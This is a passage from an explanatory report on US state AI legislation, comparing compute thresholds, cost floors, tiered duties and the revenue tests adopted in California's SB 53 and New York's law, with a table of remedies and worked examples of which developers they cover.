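*Certified Safe* proposes the remedy that best fits the disagreement, a system of tiers. Developers just above the lowest threshold would only have to report their models, and those above higher thresholds would face more scrutiny, up to a full approval process. A company with a $60 million run above 10^26 operations would then have to file a report, so the regulator would know that the model existed. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter. The model's test results, and perhaps its number of users, would then help determine which safety measures its developer needs.

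| Remedy | Does cheaper compute still exempt models? | What happens to smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Either test triggers the law | Not above 10^26 operations | Full duties once they pass 10^26 |
| Regular review of the operation count only | Yes, once the floor sets the cut-off | The floor still spares them |
| Agency power over both numbers | Only if the agency allows it | Depends on the agency |
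| Tiers | Not from the lowest tier, if operations define it | Lighter duties |

### The turn to company revenue

California and New York ended up with something close to a tiered system, because both reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

However, a revenue test covers different companies than a cost floor does. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. SB 1047 would have exempted the model, while SB 53 imposes its heavier duties on the company. Now suppose a startup with $100 million in revenue spends $1 billion of its investors' money on a training run. SB 1047 would have covered the model in full, but under SB 53 the startup has only the lighter duties unless its combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds the limit. AI startups can raise that much early. *Certified Safe* notes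 that investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024.

Price erosion does not appear in the record as a reason for either state's choice. Newsom did not mention the falling price of compute in his veto message, and the law firms Cooley and Morrison Foerster described New York's amendment as a move towards California's law. The timing is also inconclusive. H100 rents were close to their lowest point when Newsom signed SB 53 in autumn 2025, but were rising by the time New York dropped its floor the following March.
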